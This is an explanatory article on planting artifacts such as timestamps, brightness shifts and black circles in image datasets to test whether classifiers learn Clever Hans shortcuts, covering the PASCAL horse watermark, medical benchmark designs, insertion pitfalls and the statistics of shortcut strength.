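# Planted artifacts as a test for Clever Hans shortcuts in image classifiers

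## The Clever Hans problem and the reason for planting artifacts

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "horse" or "car". Instead of following handwritten rules, it is trained by adjusting its internal numbers, often millions of them, until the scores agree with the labels that people have attached to a large collection of example pictures. Because training optimizes only for this agreement, the classifier can learn to rely on a feature that happens to accompany a label instead of on the object itself. If many of the horse pictures have a stamp in one corner, for example, it can identify them by the stamp. Researchers call a rule like this a shortcut, meaning that it succeeds on the training data but relies on a cue unrelated to the intended task. The visible cue, such as a stamp, a timestamp or a shift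 in brightness, is the artifact, and a classifier that scores well by using a shortcut is a Clever Hans classifier.

To study the problem under controlled conditions, researchers plant the artifact themselves. For example, they print a timestamp on some images of one class, train a classifier on the result, and test whether its predictions depend on the timestamp. They plant artifacts, even though many shortcuts arise by accident, because trying to learn from the accidental ones can go wrong.

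The Clever Hans problem is named after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions by tapping his hoof. When told that the eighth of the month was a Tuesday and asked for the date of the following Friday, he tapped eleven times. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager and a zoo director, reported that it had found no tricks. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who published his findings in 1907, tested Hans with the questioner in and out of view, and found that he got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. He had been watching people's posture and faces, which tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when he reached it. More tests with the questioner in view would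 not have revealed this, because Hans would still have appeared able to count.

### The watermark on the horses

The best-known case in image recognition also involves horses. For years, researchers used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs labelled for 20 kinds of object, as a benchmark. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, explain that its makers gathered the pictures automatically from the photo site Flickr, where horse photographs very often had a copyright watermark. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, report a watermark on about a fifth of the horse images in both the training and test sets. It was at the bottom or bottom left of the image, and nobody noticed it for almost a decade. Presumably nobody had checked thousands of images for such marks,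 and Samek and Müller add that someone who did could easily have missed them.

The problem came to light when Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared a Fisher vector classifier with a deep neural network. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that applies a linear rule to summary statistics of small image patches. A deep neural network is a stack of layers, each of which computes its numbers from those of the layer before. On horses, the Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45% average precision and the network 81.60%. Average precision reaches 100% when a classifier ranks every true horse picture above all the others. On sheep, the Fisher vector classifier scored 49.58% and the network 74.04%. Anyone judging by these scores would have concluded that the older model had trouble with sheep but not with horses.

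Bach and colleagues then computed attribution maps, which are heatmaps that score how much each pixel contributed to a model's output. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output score f(x) for an image x and hands it back through the model one stage at a time. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed, until every pixel p has a number R_p. In the basic form of the method these numbers add up to the original score:

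$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

The high values lay on the horse for the deep network, but on the watermark in the bottom-left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. For that classifier, an average over many horse pictures also had high values in that corner.

A heatmap suggests a cause, but firmer evidence came from changing the picture, much as Pfungst changed what Hans could see. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the watermark out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the deep network's output stayed virtually the same. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

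These demonstrations on individual pictures show that the watermark could decide the answer, but not how much of the 80% score depended on it. The watermark cannot explain the whole score, because a rule that responded to it alone would find only about a fifth of the horses. Many of the other horse pictures came from show-jumping events, and when Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps by similarity, they found some that centred on the wooden hurdles and some that picked out a horse and rider.

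The same grouping also exposed a shortcut in the deep network, in a different class. The network accepted only square inputs, so the researchers had padded each picture by repeating its border pixels, which for aeroplanes mostly produced smooth blue strips of sky. The network came to recognise aeroplanes partly by these strips, and changing the padding strongly changed its output. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) trained another kind of deep network, an anomaly detector, to separate PASCAL's horse pictures from ordinary images. In some pictures its highest scores fell on the watermark, and in others on bars and fences. The problem also extends beyond this one old benchmark. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists watermarks, backgrounds and textures among the cues that image classifiers exploit, with hospital identifiers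 as a counterpart in medicine.

### Why the test score did not catch it

Developers normally divide a collection of pictures at random, train the classifier on one part (the training set) and measure its accuracy on the other (the test set). This train/test split catches memorisation well, because a rule that only fits particular pictures fails on new ones.

A test set cannot catch a shortcut that is also present in the training set, and a random split almost guarantees that both sets will contain it. Suppose a collection has 1,000 horse pictures and 200 of them carry a watermark. If they are split at random into two sets of 500, each set will contain about 100 watermarked horses, give or take six. The watermark is then as good a sign of "horse" in the test set as it was in training, so relying on it improves accuracy equally in both. A larger collection makes this worse, if anything, because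 the proportions in the two sets will be even closer.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network, as a toy example, to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on test images with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when position no longer went with shape, so it had been classifying by position. Geirhos and colleagues count at least three rules that solve the original task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three work on test images from the same source as the training images, so we can't determine which rule a network uses from its score on those images.

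The remedy is a test set in which the cue no longer predicts the label, but building one requires knowing what the cue is. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a laboratory anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were following the smell of the paint. Their ability vanished once the experimenters controlled for smell, but somebody first had to think of doing so.

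The other option is to look inside the model. One way is to use attribution maps, which a person can inspect without knowing the cue beforehand. A second family of methods uses latent activations, the numbers that a network's inner layers compute for an image. A layer with 512 units turns each image into 512 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space. Images that share a feature often lie to one side of that space. A concept direction, or concept activation vector (CAV), is a direction in the space that represents such a feature. To find one for a timestamp, a researcher collects the activations of images with and without the timestamp and computes the direction that separates the two groups, in the simplest version by subtracting one group's average from the other's. How far a new image lies along that direction indicates how strongly the layer registers a timestamp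 in it, but not whether the model's final answer depends on the timestamp. The method also requires images that someone has already sorted by whether they contain the timestamp.

### Why shortcuts found by accident make poor tests

PASCAL's watermark is strong evidence that the problem exists, because it is a real, documented artifact that at least one classifier demonstrably used. But it has several gaps as a test bed for finding out when classifiers take shortcuts or whether a method detects them.

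Nobody knows for certain which images carry the cue. "About a fifth" is an estimate people made by looking at the images after a heatmap had shown them where to look. Faint or cropped marks are easy to miss, and people who manually inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes missed the padding strips on the aeroplanes. If the only shortcuts on record are those found with heatmaps, counting successes will overstate how well heatmaps detect shortcuts, because the ones they missed are never counted.

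It is also uncertain whether a given model uses the cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, in which a feature irrelevant to the task goes together with the label in the data, from a shortcut, which exists only once a model bases its decisions on that correlation. The watermark was also available to the deep network, which did not use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this partly to the network's earlier training on ImageNet, a much larger collection with horse-like categories of its own. That is plausible, but the two models differed in design, in prior training and even in which edition of PASCAL they learned from, so the comparison cannot show which difference was responsible.

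It is also hard to tell what the model would have answered without the cue. An editor can remove a watermark but has to invent the pixels underneath, and a clumsy repair may itself affect the output. Other cues cannot be removed at all. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats largely by the water below them, but a photograph of a boat on dry land differs from one of a boat at sea in lighting, angle and background, and usually shows a different boat. Any of these differences could explain a change in the classifier's answer.

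Lastly, researchers can't choose the strength of a cue that was already in the data. The watermark was on one in five of the horse pictures. We can't tell from this collection as it stands whether a classifier would still have learned the watermark if it were on one picture in fifty, or would have ignored the horse altogether if it were on nineteen in twenty.

### What planting supplies

Planting fills these gaps because the researcher inserts the artifact, using a short program, into an ordinary image collection called the host dataset. This provides four things that an accidental shortcut does not.

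- There is a label for every affected image. The program can record which files it altered, so the list is complete and nobody has to search. The two piles that a concept direction requires are there from the start.
- Where the artifact is localised, meaning that it occupies a known region as a timestamp does, there is a pixel mask: an exact record of which pixels belong to it. A researcher can then calculate what share of an attribution map falls on the timestamp, where otherwise someone would have to judge by eye. A brightness shift changes the whole image and has no such mask, which makes it a harder case for heatmaps.
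- Each picture can exist in two versions that differ only in the artifact. If x is the untouched photograph and x′ the same photograph with the timestamp, then f(x′) − f(x) is the effect of the timestamp on the score for that image. Lighting, pose and background cancel out because they are identical.
- The strength of the shortcut can be set. The artifact can go on none of a class's images, on all of them, or on any share in between, and training one model at each setting reveals where reliance begins. The setting of zero provides a control model, trained in the same way on the same photographs without the artifact.

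Planting artifacts resembles a backdoor attack, in which an adversary secretly plants a trigger to make the finished model err on command. But the researcher plants an artifact openly, to find out whether the model relies on it.

Researchers who plant an artifact know it is in the data, but they still have to measure whether a model relies on it. A classifier trained on timestamped pictures may not use the timestamp, just as PASCAL's copyright watermark was decisive for one model's predictions and had no effect on another's. The dataset also keeps any accidental cues it already had. If a timestamp were added to PASCAL's horse pictures, a fifth of them would still carry the watermark, and a model that ignored the timestamp might still be recognising horses by the watermark.

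## Building a dataset with a planted artifact

A planted artifact is useful only if it is the sole difference between an altered image and its original, and most of the work goes into ensuring this. The researcher first chooses a host task, an artifact, and a biased class, whose images will receive the artifact. They then split the data, select the images to alter, and insert the artifact. For each altered image, they save a clean copy and a mask of the artifact's pixels, and they label every image in the dataset by whether it carries the artifact. Finally, they build two test sets, one without the artifact and one with it on every image.

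In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) built two medical datasets with planted artifacts. One starts from ISIC2019, which has 25,331 pictures of skin lesions in eight classes, including melanoma. They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images. The other starts from the Pediatric Bone Age dataset, which has 12,611 X-ray images of children's hands, from which a classifier estimates how mature the skeleton is. They brightened 20% of the images in one age group.

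### Choosing the task, the class and the artifact

A classifier has to be able to learn the host task without the artifact. If it can't distinguish a melanoma from a mole by the lesion alone, testing it with a planted timestamp won't reveal whether it would rely on the timestamp when it could have used the lesion instead.

The task also needs a fixed set of classes, so that the artifact can be paired with one of them. Bone age is measured in months, so Pahde and colleagues divided the range into five bins: 0–46, 47–91, 92–137, 138–182 and 183–228 months. They call the bins equal-sized. Each spans about 45.6 months (228 divided by five), but the number of children in each could differ a lot. Altering 20% of the chosen bin would therefore mean 504 images only if that bin held a fifth of the 12,611 images, or 2,522.

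Every host dataset also has accidental cues. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, note that ISIC2019 is known for colourful band-aids near benign lesions and for rulers and skin markers beside malignant ones, so a melanoma image with a planted timestamp may also show a ruler. Their other hosts have such cues too. In HyperKvasir, a collection of endoscopy images of the digestive tract, insertion tubes appear mostly in images without disease. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, pacemakers are more common in patients with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The researchers used a subset of 28,878 of CheXpert's 224,316 images, for which others had already recorded whether a pacemaker is present. Such labels let a researcher check whether the planted artifact was added disproportionately to images that already had a real one.

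The biased class determines which mistakes the shortcut will cause. With the timestamp on melanoma images, a classifier that relies on it will raise a false alarm by labelling a stamped mole a melanoma. The real band-aids appear with benign lesions, so a classifier that relies on those could label a cancer benign. For the hands, the researchers chose the middle bin, 92–137 months, or roughly seven and a half to eleven and a half years. Ordinary errors in age tend to land in a neighbouring bin, and the middle bin has neighbours on both sides. Some hands will therefore be misplaced there even without the extra brightness, so a count of such answers means little without the same count for the clean pictures.

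The artifact can be localised, like a timestamp, or unlocalised, like a brightness shift. A brightness shift has no mask, so Pahde and colleagues don't report how much of the attribution falls on it in the Bone Age models, and the 2025 paper leaves out its brightness dataset when testing a correction method that needs masks. But real medical scanners differ slightly in brightness and colour, and a test bed made only of timestamps would favour methods that work by identifying a region of the image. Both papers use both kinds of artifact.

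For the 2025 datasets, Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to HyperKvasir images, like the ones scanning devices add, and brightened CheXpert images. In ISIC2019 they added a black circle like the one a microscope leaves around a lesion. They call this last artifact a brightness shift in one sentence of the appendix, but it is a circle in the appendix's table, the main text and the example images. The table below lists the five datasets, with the biased-class proportion, p, in the last column. This is the share of the biased class's images that carry the artifact. All five designs are one-sided, meaning that no other class receives the artifact.

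| Host dataset | Paper | Images | Classes | Artifact | Biased class | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 2022 | 25,331 | 8 | timestamp | melanoma | 1% |
| Pediatric Bone Age | 2022 | 12,611 | 5 | brightness | 92–137 months | 20% |
| HyperKvasir | 2025 | 10,662 | 2 | timestamp | disease | 10% |
| CheXpert (subset) | 2025 | 28,878 | 2 | brightness | cardiomegaly | 10% |
| ISIC2019 | 2025 | 25,331 | 8 | black circle | melanoma | 20% |

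HyperKvasir has 23 classes of findings, which the researchers merged into "disease" and "no disease". Merging makes the biased class broad. The timestamp can appear on a picture of a polyp or of an inflamed oesophagus, so it may be the simplest feature the stamped pictures share.

### Splitting the data and drawing the images

The dataset should be split before the artifact is inserted. Otherwise, a random split would put some melanoma images with the artifact in the test set, and the score meant to measure performance without the artifact would include them. Both papers use 80% of each dataset for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. For ISIC2019 that is about 20,265, 2,533 and 2,533 images, and for Bone Age about 10,089, 1,261 and 1,261. For HyperKvasir, Pahde and colleagues specify that the altered 10% are training images.

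The right choice is less obvious for the validation set, which researchers use to choose settings and decide which version of a model to keep. If it has stamps at the same rate as the training set, it favors models that use the shortcut, just as training does. This would also happen in a real project where nobody knew about the cue. A validation set without stamps doesn't give those models this advantage. Either choice is defensible as long as every model in a comparison gets the same one.

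Splitting by patient is safer when patients have several images each. The full CheXpert collection averages more than three X-rays per person across 65,240 people, so splitting by image would put X-rays of the same person in both the training and test sets.

Next the researcher draws the images to alter. If the biased class has n training images, the number to draw is

$$k = \text{round}(p \cdot n)$$

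at random and without repeats. Tossing a weighted coin for each image would give the right share only on average. In a class with 4,000 training images and p = 1%, the expected number is 40 with a standard deviation of about 6, so two datasets with the same nominal setting could easily have 34 and 46 stamps.

It is better to shuffle the file list once, record the random seed and take the first k files than to take the first 40 in their original order. ISIC2019 merges several older collections, so if the files are in order of origin, all the stamps could go on pictures from one source, and the network might learn the look of that source's camera. With a single shuffle, raising p later adds images to the altered set without replacing any, so the training sets for two values of p differ only in the added stamps.

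### Inserting the artifact

A text overlay needs only a few lines of pseudocode:

```
add_timestamp(image, text, font_size, margin):
    out  = copy of image
    mask = array of zeros with the image's height and width
    w, h = width and height of the text at font_size
    left = image.width  - margin - w
    top  = image.height - margin - h
    draw text on out  at (left, top) in white
    draw text on mask at (left, top) with value 1
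    return out, mask
```

The function works on a copy of the image, so the original is unchanged. It draws the text on both the copy and the mask so that the two match. Some researchers may prefer a mask that covers the whole rectangle around the text, since attribution maps are often too blurry to separate a letter from the gap beside it. The two kinds of mask will give different scores for the same map, so scores are comparable only if they use the same kind.

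Pictures should be resized to the network's input size before they are stamped, so that every picture gets the same stamp. If they are stamped first and then resized to a height of 224 pixels, a stamp 20 pixels tall shrinks to between 4 and 5 pixels on a picture that was 1,000 pixels high, and to 9 on one that was 500 pixels high.

The text can be the same string in every image or a different date in each. A fixed string in a fixed place produces the same pixels every time, so it is about as easy a cue as a network could get. Changing dates are closer to what a real device prints, and a network can exploit them fully only if it responds to digits in general.

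For a brightness shift, the pseudocode is even shorter:

```
brighten(image, shift):
    x = image converted to decimal numbers
    y = x + shift
    clipped = share of pixels where y > 255
    out = y limited to the range 0 to 255, then rounded
    return out, clipped
```

An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Arithmetic restricted to that range can wrap around, so 250 + 40 becomes 34 and the brightest bone in an X-ray turns almost black. The first line prevents this by converting the values to decimal numbers. The sum is then 290, and the limiting step, called clipping, reduces it to 255.

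Multiplying every pixel by a factor such as 1.2 leaves a different cue from adding a constant. Multiplication brightens mainly the hand because a black background stays black, whereas addition turns the background grey, so a network could detect the shift from an empty corner alone. Pahde and colleagues describe their Bone Age artifact only as an increase in pixel values, which could mean either method.

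Neither paper's dataset description includes the font, text size, position or amount of added brightness. The researchers released their code for the 2025 datasets, and anyone reproducing the same images would need the values set there. The omission matters because a large white stamp and a small grey one are different cues, and p alone doesn't describe how easy either is to learn.

### Storing the records and building the test sets

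The program should write one row per image, recording its file name, class and split, whether it contains the artifact, and where its clean copy and mask are stored. The same record should include the random seed and the insertion settings. All of these fields apply to the stamped melanomas, and all except the mask apply to the brightened hands.

A network may use only some of the pixels in the mask. Pahde and colleagues found that the models relied mainly on the border of the black circle in ISIC2019 rather than its whole area. Attribution maps that traced the border therefore overlapped poorly with the mask, even though they may have correctly shown what the models used. Storing a second mask for the border alone would make it possible to tell an inaccurate map from an accurate map of a model that relies on the border.

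The clean test set contains the held-out images without the planted artifact. For the artifact test set, the program inserts the artifact into every one of these images, whatever its class. This gives about 2,533 image pairs for ISIC2019 and about 1,261 for Bone Age. Inserting the artifact everywhere breaks its link with the label, since a timestamp on every image doesn't help identify melanomas.

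The biased class, melanoma, should be counted separately, however. The timestamp indicates the right answer on melanoma images, so a model that uses it may do better on stamped melanomas than on clean ones. In a combined count, this gain would hide part of the loss on the other classes.

Pahde and colleagues also used the pairs to calculate how adding the artifact changed each image's latent activations. This gave them a known direction for every image, which they could compare with concept activation vectors.

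### Printed text, pasted objects and synthetic birds

Printed text is easy to insert and comes with an exact mask, but it is more uniform than most real artifacts. Band-aids, for example, vary in colour, shape and lighting, so a method that finds a white timestamp may miss them. For their experiments on real artifacts, Pahde and colleagues therefore cut band-aids, rulers and skin markers out of ISIC2019 images known to contain them and pasted them onto test images.

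Cutting out an artifact requires an outline, and drawing thousands by hand is laborious, so the researchers estimated the outlines automatically. In the 2025 paper's version, the program computes a heatmap for the artifact's concept direction and keeps the pixels above a threshold. The resulting outline can cut off part of the band-aid or include a rim of another patient's skin. Pahde and colleagues themselves call the evaluation with estimated masks error-prone. It is also somewhat circular, because the heatmap comes from a model. If the model responds only to part of a band-aid, as it did with the border of the black circle, the cut-out will contain only that part.

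In these experiments, band-aids were pasted only into the test images. Those in the training images were there by accident, so nobody had chosen how often they appeared. A researcher could also paste cut-outs into the training images, which would give a realistic artifact at a chosen p. The training and test cut-outs would have to be different band-aids, or the test would only show that the network recognises the ones it has seen.

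Fully synthetic pictures offer even more control. The FunnyBirds framework assembles an artificial bird from five parts, with 4 beaks, 3 eyes, 4 feet, 9 tails and 6 wings available, which gives 2,592 combinations. Pahde and colleagues used it to make a dataset of ten classes, each defined by exactly one part. Four classes each have their own yellow beak, and the other six each have their own wing, in one of two shapes and in red, green or blue. The program chooses all the other parts at random for each bird. It generated 500 training and 100 test images per class, and the researchers set aside a tenth of the 5,000 training images for validation. To remove the defining part, the researchers swap it for another, such as the first yellow beak for the third, and leave the rest of the bird unchanged.

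The defining part is the only valid evidence for the class here, not a shortcut, so a model that classifies the birds well has to use it. This gives a test of explanation methods a known right answer. A timestamp on a melanoma image can't provide one, because a classifier may have learned the lesion and ignored the timestamp.

As described, though, the design seems to allow pictures that don't determine their own label. The four beaks and six wings that define the classes appear to be the only ones in the dataset, so a bird with the first yellow beak and a red wing of the first shape would fit two classes. Perhaps the generator used other colours or had a rule against such combinations. Before training on any synthetic dataset, it is worth counting the pictures that fit more than one class.

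Synthetic birds are a good choice for checking whether an explanation method can find a feature that the model must be using, but a poor basis for claims about clinical images, which have noise, varied lighting and evidence that even doctors find hard to describe. ISIC2019 and the hand X-rays have all of these, but they also have accidental cues that nobody has fully listed. The same trade-off applies on a smaller scale to the choice of artifact. A black circle is more realistic than a red square, but some ISIC2019 images may already have a real circle, and the program's records would list those as clean.

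### Faults that spoil the dataset

A planted artifact can hide the evidence that the classifier is supposed to use. If a timestamp lies across a lesion, accuracy on the artifact test set will fall even for a classifier that never learned to use the timestamp. A black circle can do the same by cutting off the edge of a large lesion. Running the control model on both test sets can detect this. Because that model never saw the timestamp in training, any drop in its accuracy on the artifact set comes from the covered lesion or the unfamiliar look of the altered picture. Placing the stamp in a corner usually helps, and where lesion outlines exist, the program can reject any position that overlaps one.

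Clipping destroys evidence less visibly. With a shift of 40, every pixel value from 215 upwards becomes 255, so 41 shades of grey merge into one. Bones are the bright part of an X-ray, so clipping first removes the detail needed to judge a child's age. The function above returns the share of clipped pixels, which serves as an early warning. A fall in the control model's accuracy confirms the damage.

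Other faults remove the artifact before the picture reaches the network. Many training programs resize a picture to 256 × 256 pixels and then keep the central 224 × 224, which cuts 16 pixels from each side. This removes all of a stamp that is 12 pixels tall and 2 pixels from the bottom edge. Random crops remove the stamp from some training pictures, so it reaches the network at a rate below p.

Per-image normalisation does the same to brightness. This common step subtracts a picture's mean pixel value μ from each pixel x and divides by the picture's standard deviation σ. If the researcher has added a constant b to every pixel, the mean rises by b as well and the standard deviation stays the same:

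$$\frac{(x+b)-(\mu+b)}{\sigma}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If the program normalises each picture with that picture's own mean and standard deviation, adding a constant to every pixel gives the same result as the clean picture. Multiplying every pixel by a positive factor also changes nothing, because the factor cancels from the numerator and denominator. In both cases, only clipping and rounding cause differences. If the program instead uses one fixed mean and standard deviation for the whole dataset, the shift remains after normalisation.

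If preprocessing erases the artifact, the classifier gives the same answers on the clean and artifact test sets, just as it would if it had not learned the shortcut. To check for this, a researcher can run both versions of a picture through the complete preprocessing and subtract one from the other. If the difference is zero or close to it, the artifact never reached the network.

That check can miss colour augmentation, which is applied only during training and randomly brightens or darkens each picture so that the network learns to tolerate such changes. If these changes go up to 40% in either direction, they will often hide a planted increase of 20%. Comparing the average brightness of training images with and without the planted increase, after augmentation, shows how much of the difference remains.

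The last fault adds a cue instead of removing one. Suppose the host images are JPEGs, which save space by discarding fine detail in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. If a program opens 1% of the melanoma images, prints a timestamp on each and saves them as JPEGs again, those images have been compressed twice and all the others once. The second compression leaves faint traces across the whole picture, and a network can learn these instead of the timestamp. Attribution maps would then score badly for highlighting areas outside the mask, even though they might be correct.

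Subtracting each altered image from its clean copy reveals any unintended differences, since every pixel outside the mask should give exactly zero. To prevent these differences, the researcher can open, resize and save all images the same way, using a lossless format such as PNG. Inserting the artifact in memory each time the program loads a picture also works, because no files need to be saved. If doubts remain, the researcher can repeat the procedure with an empty string in place of the timestamp and train a classifier on the result. Any difference between its predictions for the processed files and for the untouched originals must then come from the processing.

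## Setting the strength of the shortcut

How often an artifact appears and how well it predicts the label are separate settings, so a single percentage can't describe both. Pahde and colleagues put a timestamp on only 1% of ISIC2019's melanoma images, but no other class has any timestamps. A classifier that answers "melanoma" whenever it finds a timestamp is therefore never wrong about those images.

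### Frequency and reliability

Two proportions define the design besides the biased-class proportion, p. The class share, π, is the biased class's share of the dataset, and the off-class rate, q, is the share of the other classes' images that carry the artifact.

In a dataset of N images, the biased class has πN images, and pπN of them carry the artifact. The other classes have (1 − π)N images, and q(1 − π)N of them carry it. The probability that an image with the artifact belongs to the biased class is therefore

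$$P(\text{biased class}\mid\text{artifact})=\frac{p\pi}{p\pi+q(1-\pi)}$$

In a one-sided design q is zero, so the fraction is pπ/pπ = 1 for every p above zero. Raising p from 1% to 50% gives the classifier fifty times as many training images on which the timestamp leads to the right answer, but the timestamp is equally reliable at both values.

Once q is above zero, reliability depends on p and q together. This is easiest to see in odds, meaning the probability that an image belongs to the biased class divided by the probability that it doesn't:

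$$\frac{P(\text{biased class}\mid\text{artifact})}{P(\text{other class}\mid\text{artifact})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p}{q}$$

The first factor is the odds before anyone looks for the artifact. The second, p/q, is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the artifact is in the biased class than elsewhere. If p equals q, the ratio is 1 and the artifact is useless as a cue. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, defines a spurious correlation as any case where the probability of a label given an attribute differs from the label's overall probability. Here that covers any difference between p and q, so one timestamp on one melanoma image would qualify.

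A missing artifact can also be a cue. In a one-sided design, the probability that an image without the artifact belongs to the biased class is

$$P(\text{biased class}\mid\text{no artifact})=\frac{\pi(1-p)}{1-p\pi}$$

The probability that an image without the artifact belongs to the biased class depends on p. It is close to π at p = 1% but falls to zero as p approaches 100%, where a classifier can rule out the biased class from the artifact's absence alone.

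### The counts for ISIC2019 and Bone Age

*Skin Lesion Classification Using Deep Neural Network* (2019) and *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (2026) list 4,522 melanomas among ISIC2019's 25,331 images, so π is 0.179. One percent of the melanomas is about 45 images, about 36 of which are in the 80% of the data used for training.

The usual measures of association make this shortcut look negligible. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* names the Pearson coefficient as the most common measure of correlation between features. For two yes-or-no variables it is known as phi. If a = pπ + q(1 − π) is the share of all images with the artifact, then

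$$\varphi=(p-q)\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{a(1-a)}}$$

For the timestamps, phi is about 0.09 on a scale where 1 means that the artifact and the class always go together. Mutual information gives a similar picture. It measures how much uncertainty about the class disappears, on average, when one learns whether the artifact is present:

$$I=\sum_{\text{artifact},\,\text{class}}P(\text{artifact},\text{class})\,\log_2\frac{P(\text{artifact},\text{class})}{P(\text{artifact})\,P(\text{class})}$$

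Here, the timestamp removes 0.00445 of the 0.677 bits of uncertainty about whether an image shows a melanoma, which is less than 1%.

Both numbers are small because they average over the whole dataset, and 99.8% of the images have no timestamp. The probability of melanoma is 17.9% overall, and it falls only to 17.7% for images without a timestamp but rises to 100% for the 45 images with one. Someone who screened a dataset by ranking visible features by their correlation with the label would probably overlook the timestamp.

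In the Bone Age X-rays, 20% of one age bin is brightened. The counts depend on how many images that bin holds, which Pahde and colleagues don't report. If it held a fifth of the dataset, 504 hands would be brightened, about 404 of them in training, with a phi of 0.41 and mutual information of 0.10 bits. If it held two fifths, 1,009 hands would be brightened, 807 of them in training, with a phi of 0.36 and mutual information of 0.11 bits.

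In both cases training would include more than ten times as many altered images as the timestamp dataset has. Even a bin with a tenth of the images would supply about 202. The planted brightness is no more reliable than the timestamp, though, since both designs are one-sided. (Some hands in other bins will be naturally bright, so the match is less clean in practice than on paper. Few skin photographs are likely to have a natural timestamp.)

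### Putting the artifact in other classes too

Suppose a researcher stamps 1% of the melanomas as before, but also 0.1% of the other images. ISIC2019 has 20,809 images of other lesions, so this adds only 21 stamps. Melanomas now make up 45 of the 66 stamped images, so the timestamp's reliability drops from 100% to 68%.

So few stamps make such a difference because the other lesions outnumber the melanomas by 4.6 to 1. At q = 0.22%, the two groups of stamped images are the same size, so an image with a timestamp has a 50% chance of showing a melanoma. That chance is still well above the 17.9% expected without any cue, and it falls to that level only at q = 1%.

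The table shows six settings for ISIC2019, with counts for the whole dataset.

| p | q | Stamped melanomas | Other stamped images | P(melanoma given stamp) | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 45 | 0 | 100% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 45 | 21 | 68% | 0.07 |
| 1% | 1% | 45 | 208 | 18% | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 452 | 0 | 100% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 1% | 452 | 208 | 68% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0 | 4,522 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

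The two settings with 68% reliability both have a likelihood ratio of 10, but one has ten times as many stamps. Phi can also rank settings in the opposite order from reliability. It is 0.22 for p = 10% and q = 1%, where nearly a third of the stamps are on other lesions, and 0.09 for p = 1% and q = 0, where none are. Papers should therefore report p, q and the class counts, so that readers can calculate everything else.

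A single q can hide differences among the other classes. ISIC2019 has 12,875 ordinary moles but only 239 dermatofibromas, which are benign skin growths. If the 21 extra stamps go on images drawn at random, about 13 will land on moles and most likely none on dermatofibromas. The training data would then give the classifier no evidence that a stamped lesion can be a dermatofibroma. To get counterexamples in every class, a researcher has to draw images from each class separately.

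Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used two-sided designs because some of the correction methods they compared need examples of every combination of class and cue. In one of their datasets, the task is to decide whether a face is smiling, every picture has a watermark in the lower right corner, and the cue is how opaque the watermark is. They made two versions of this and three other datasets:

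- In the symmetric version, 98% of one class and 2% of the other have the cue. The likelihood ratio is 49. With classes of equal size, an image with the cue has a 98% chance of belonging to the biased class, and an image without it has a 98% chance of belonging to the other.
- In the asymmetric version, 50% of one class and 2% of the other have the cue. The likelihood ratio is 25. An image with the cue still has a 96% chance of belonging to the biased class, but an image without it has only a 66% chance of belonging to the other.

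These versions differ almost entirely in what a missing cue indicates. A classifier could do very well on the symmetric version using the cue alone, but on the asymmetric version it would still need other information for most images.

Delzer and Bender limited each version to 800 training and 200 validation images, so the smallest group, images that go against the cue, has 8 training images and 2 validation images. Validation accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They conclude that with so few images, choosing models and settings on the validation data is unreliable. Anyone who picks a small q should therefore check how many images that is in both the training and validation sets.

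### Converting from agreement ratios

Many benchmarks instead measure the shortcut's strength by the share of images whose cue agrees with their label. In Colored MNIST, each handwritten digit has a colour that usually matches its class. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the cue is a type of image damage, such as blur or noise. In Waterbirds, photographs of birds are pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the classifier has to separate waterbirds from landbirds. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) reports a 95% correlation between background and label in the Waterbirds training set.

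With two classes, an image agrees with its label if it is in the biased class and has the cue, or in the other class and doesn't. The agreement ratio ρ is therefore

$$\rho=\pi p+(1-\pi)(1-q)$$

If the cue matches the label equally often in both classes, then p = ρ and q = 1 − ρ. In Waterbirds, 95% agreement then means that 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds have a water background, so the likelihood ratio is 19. For two classes of equal size, a "95% correlation" in this sense is a correlation coefficient (phi) of 0.90, not 0.95.

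ρ also does not always equal the reliability of the cue. If only a quarter of the photographs showed waterbirds, a water background would indicate a waterbird 86% of the time, because landbirds would make up a larger share of the photographs with water backgrounds.

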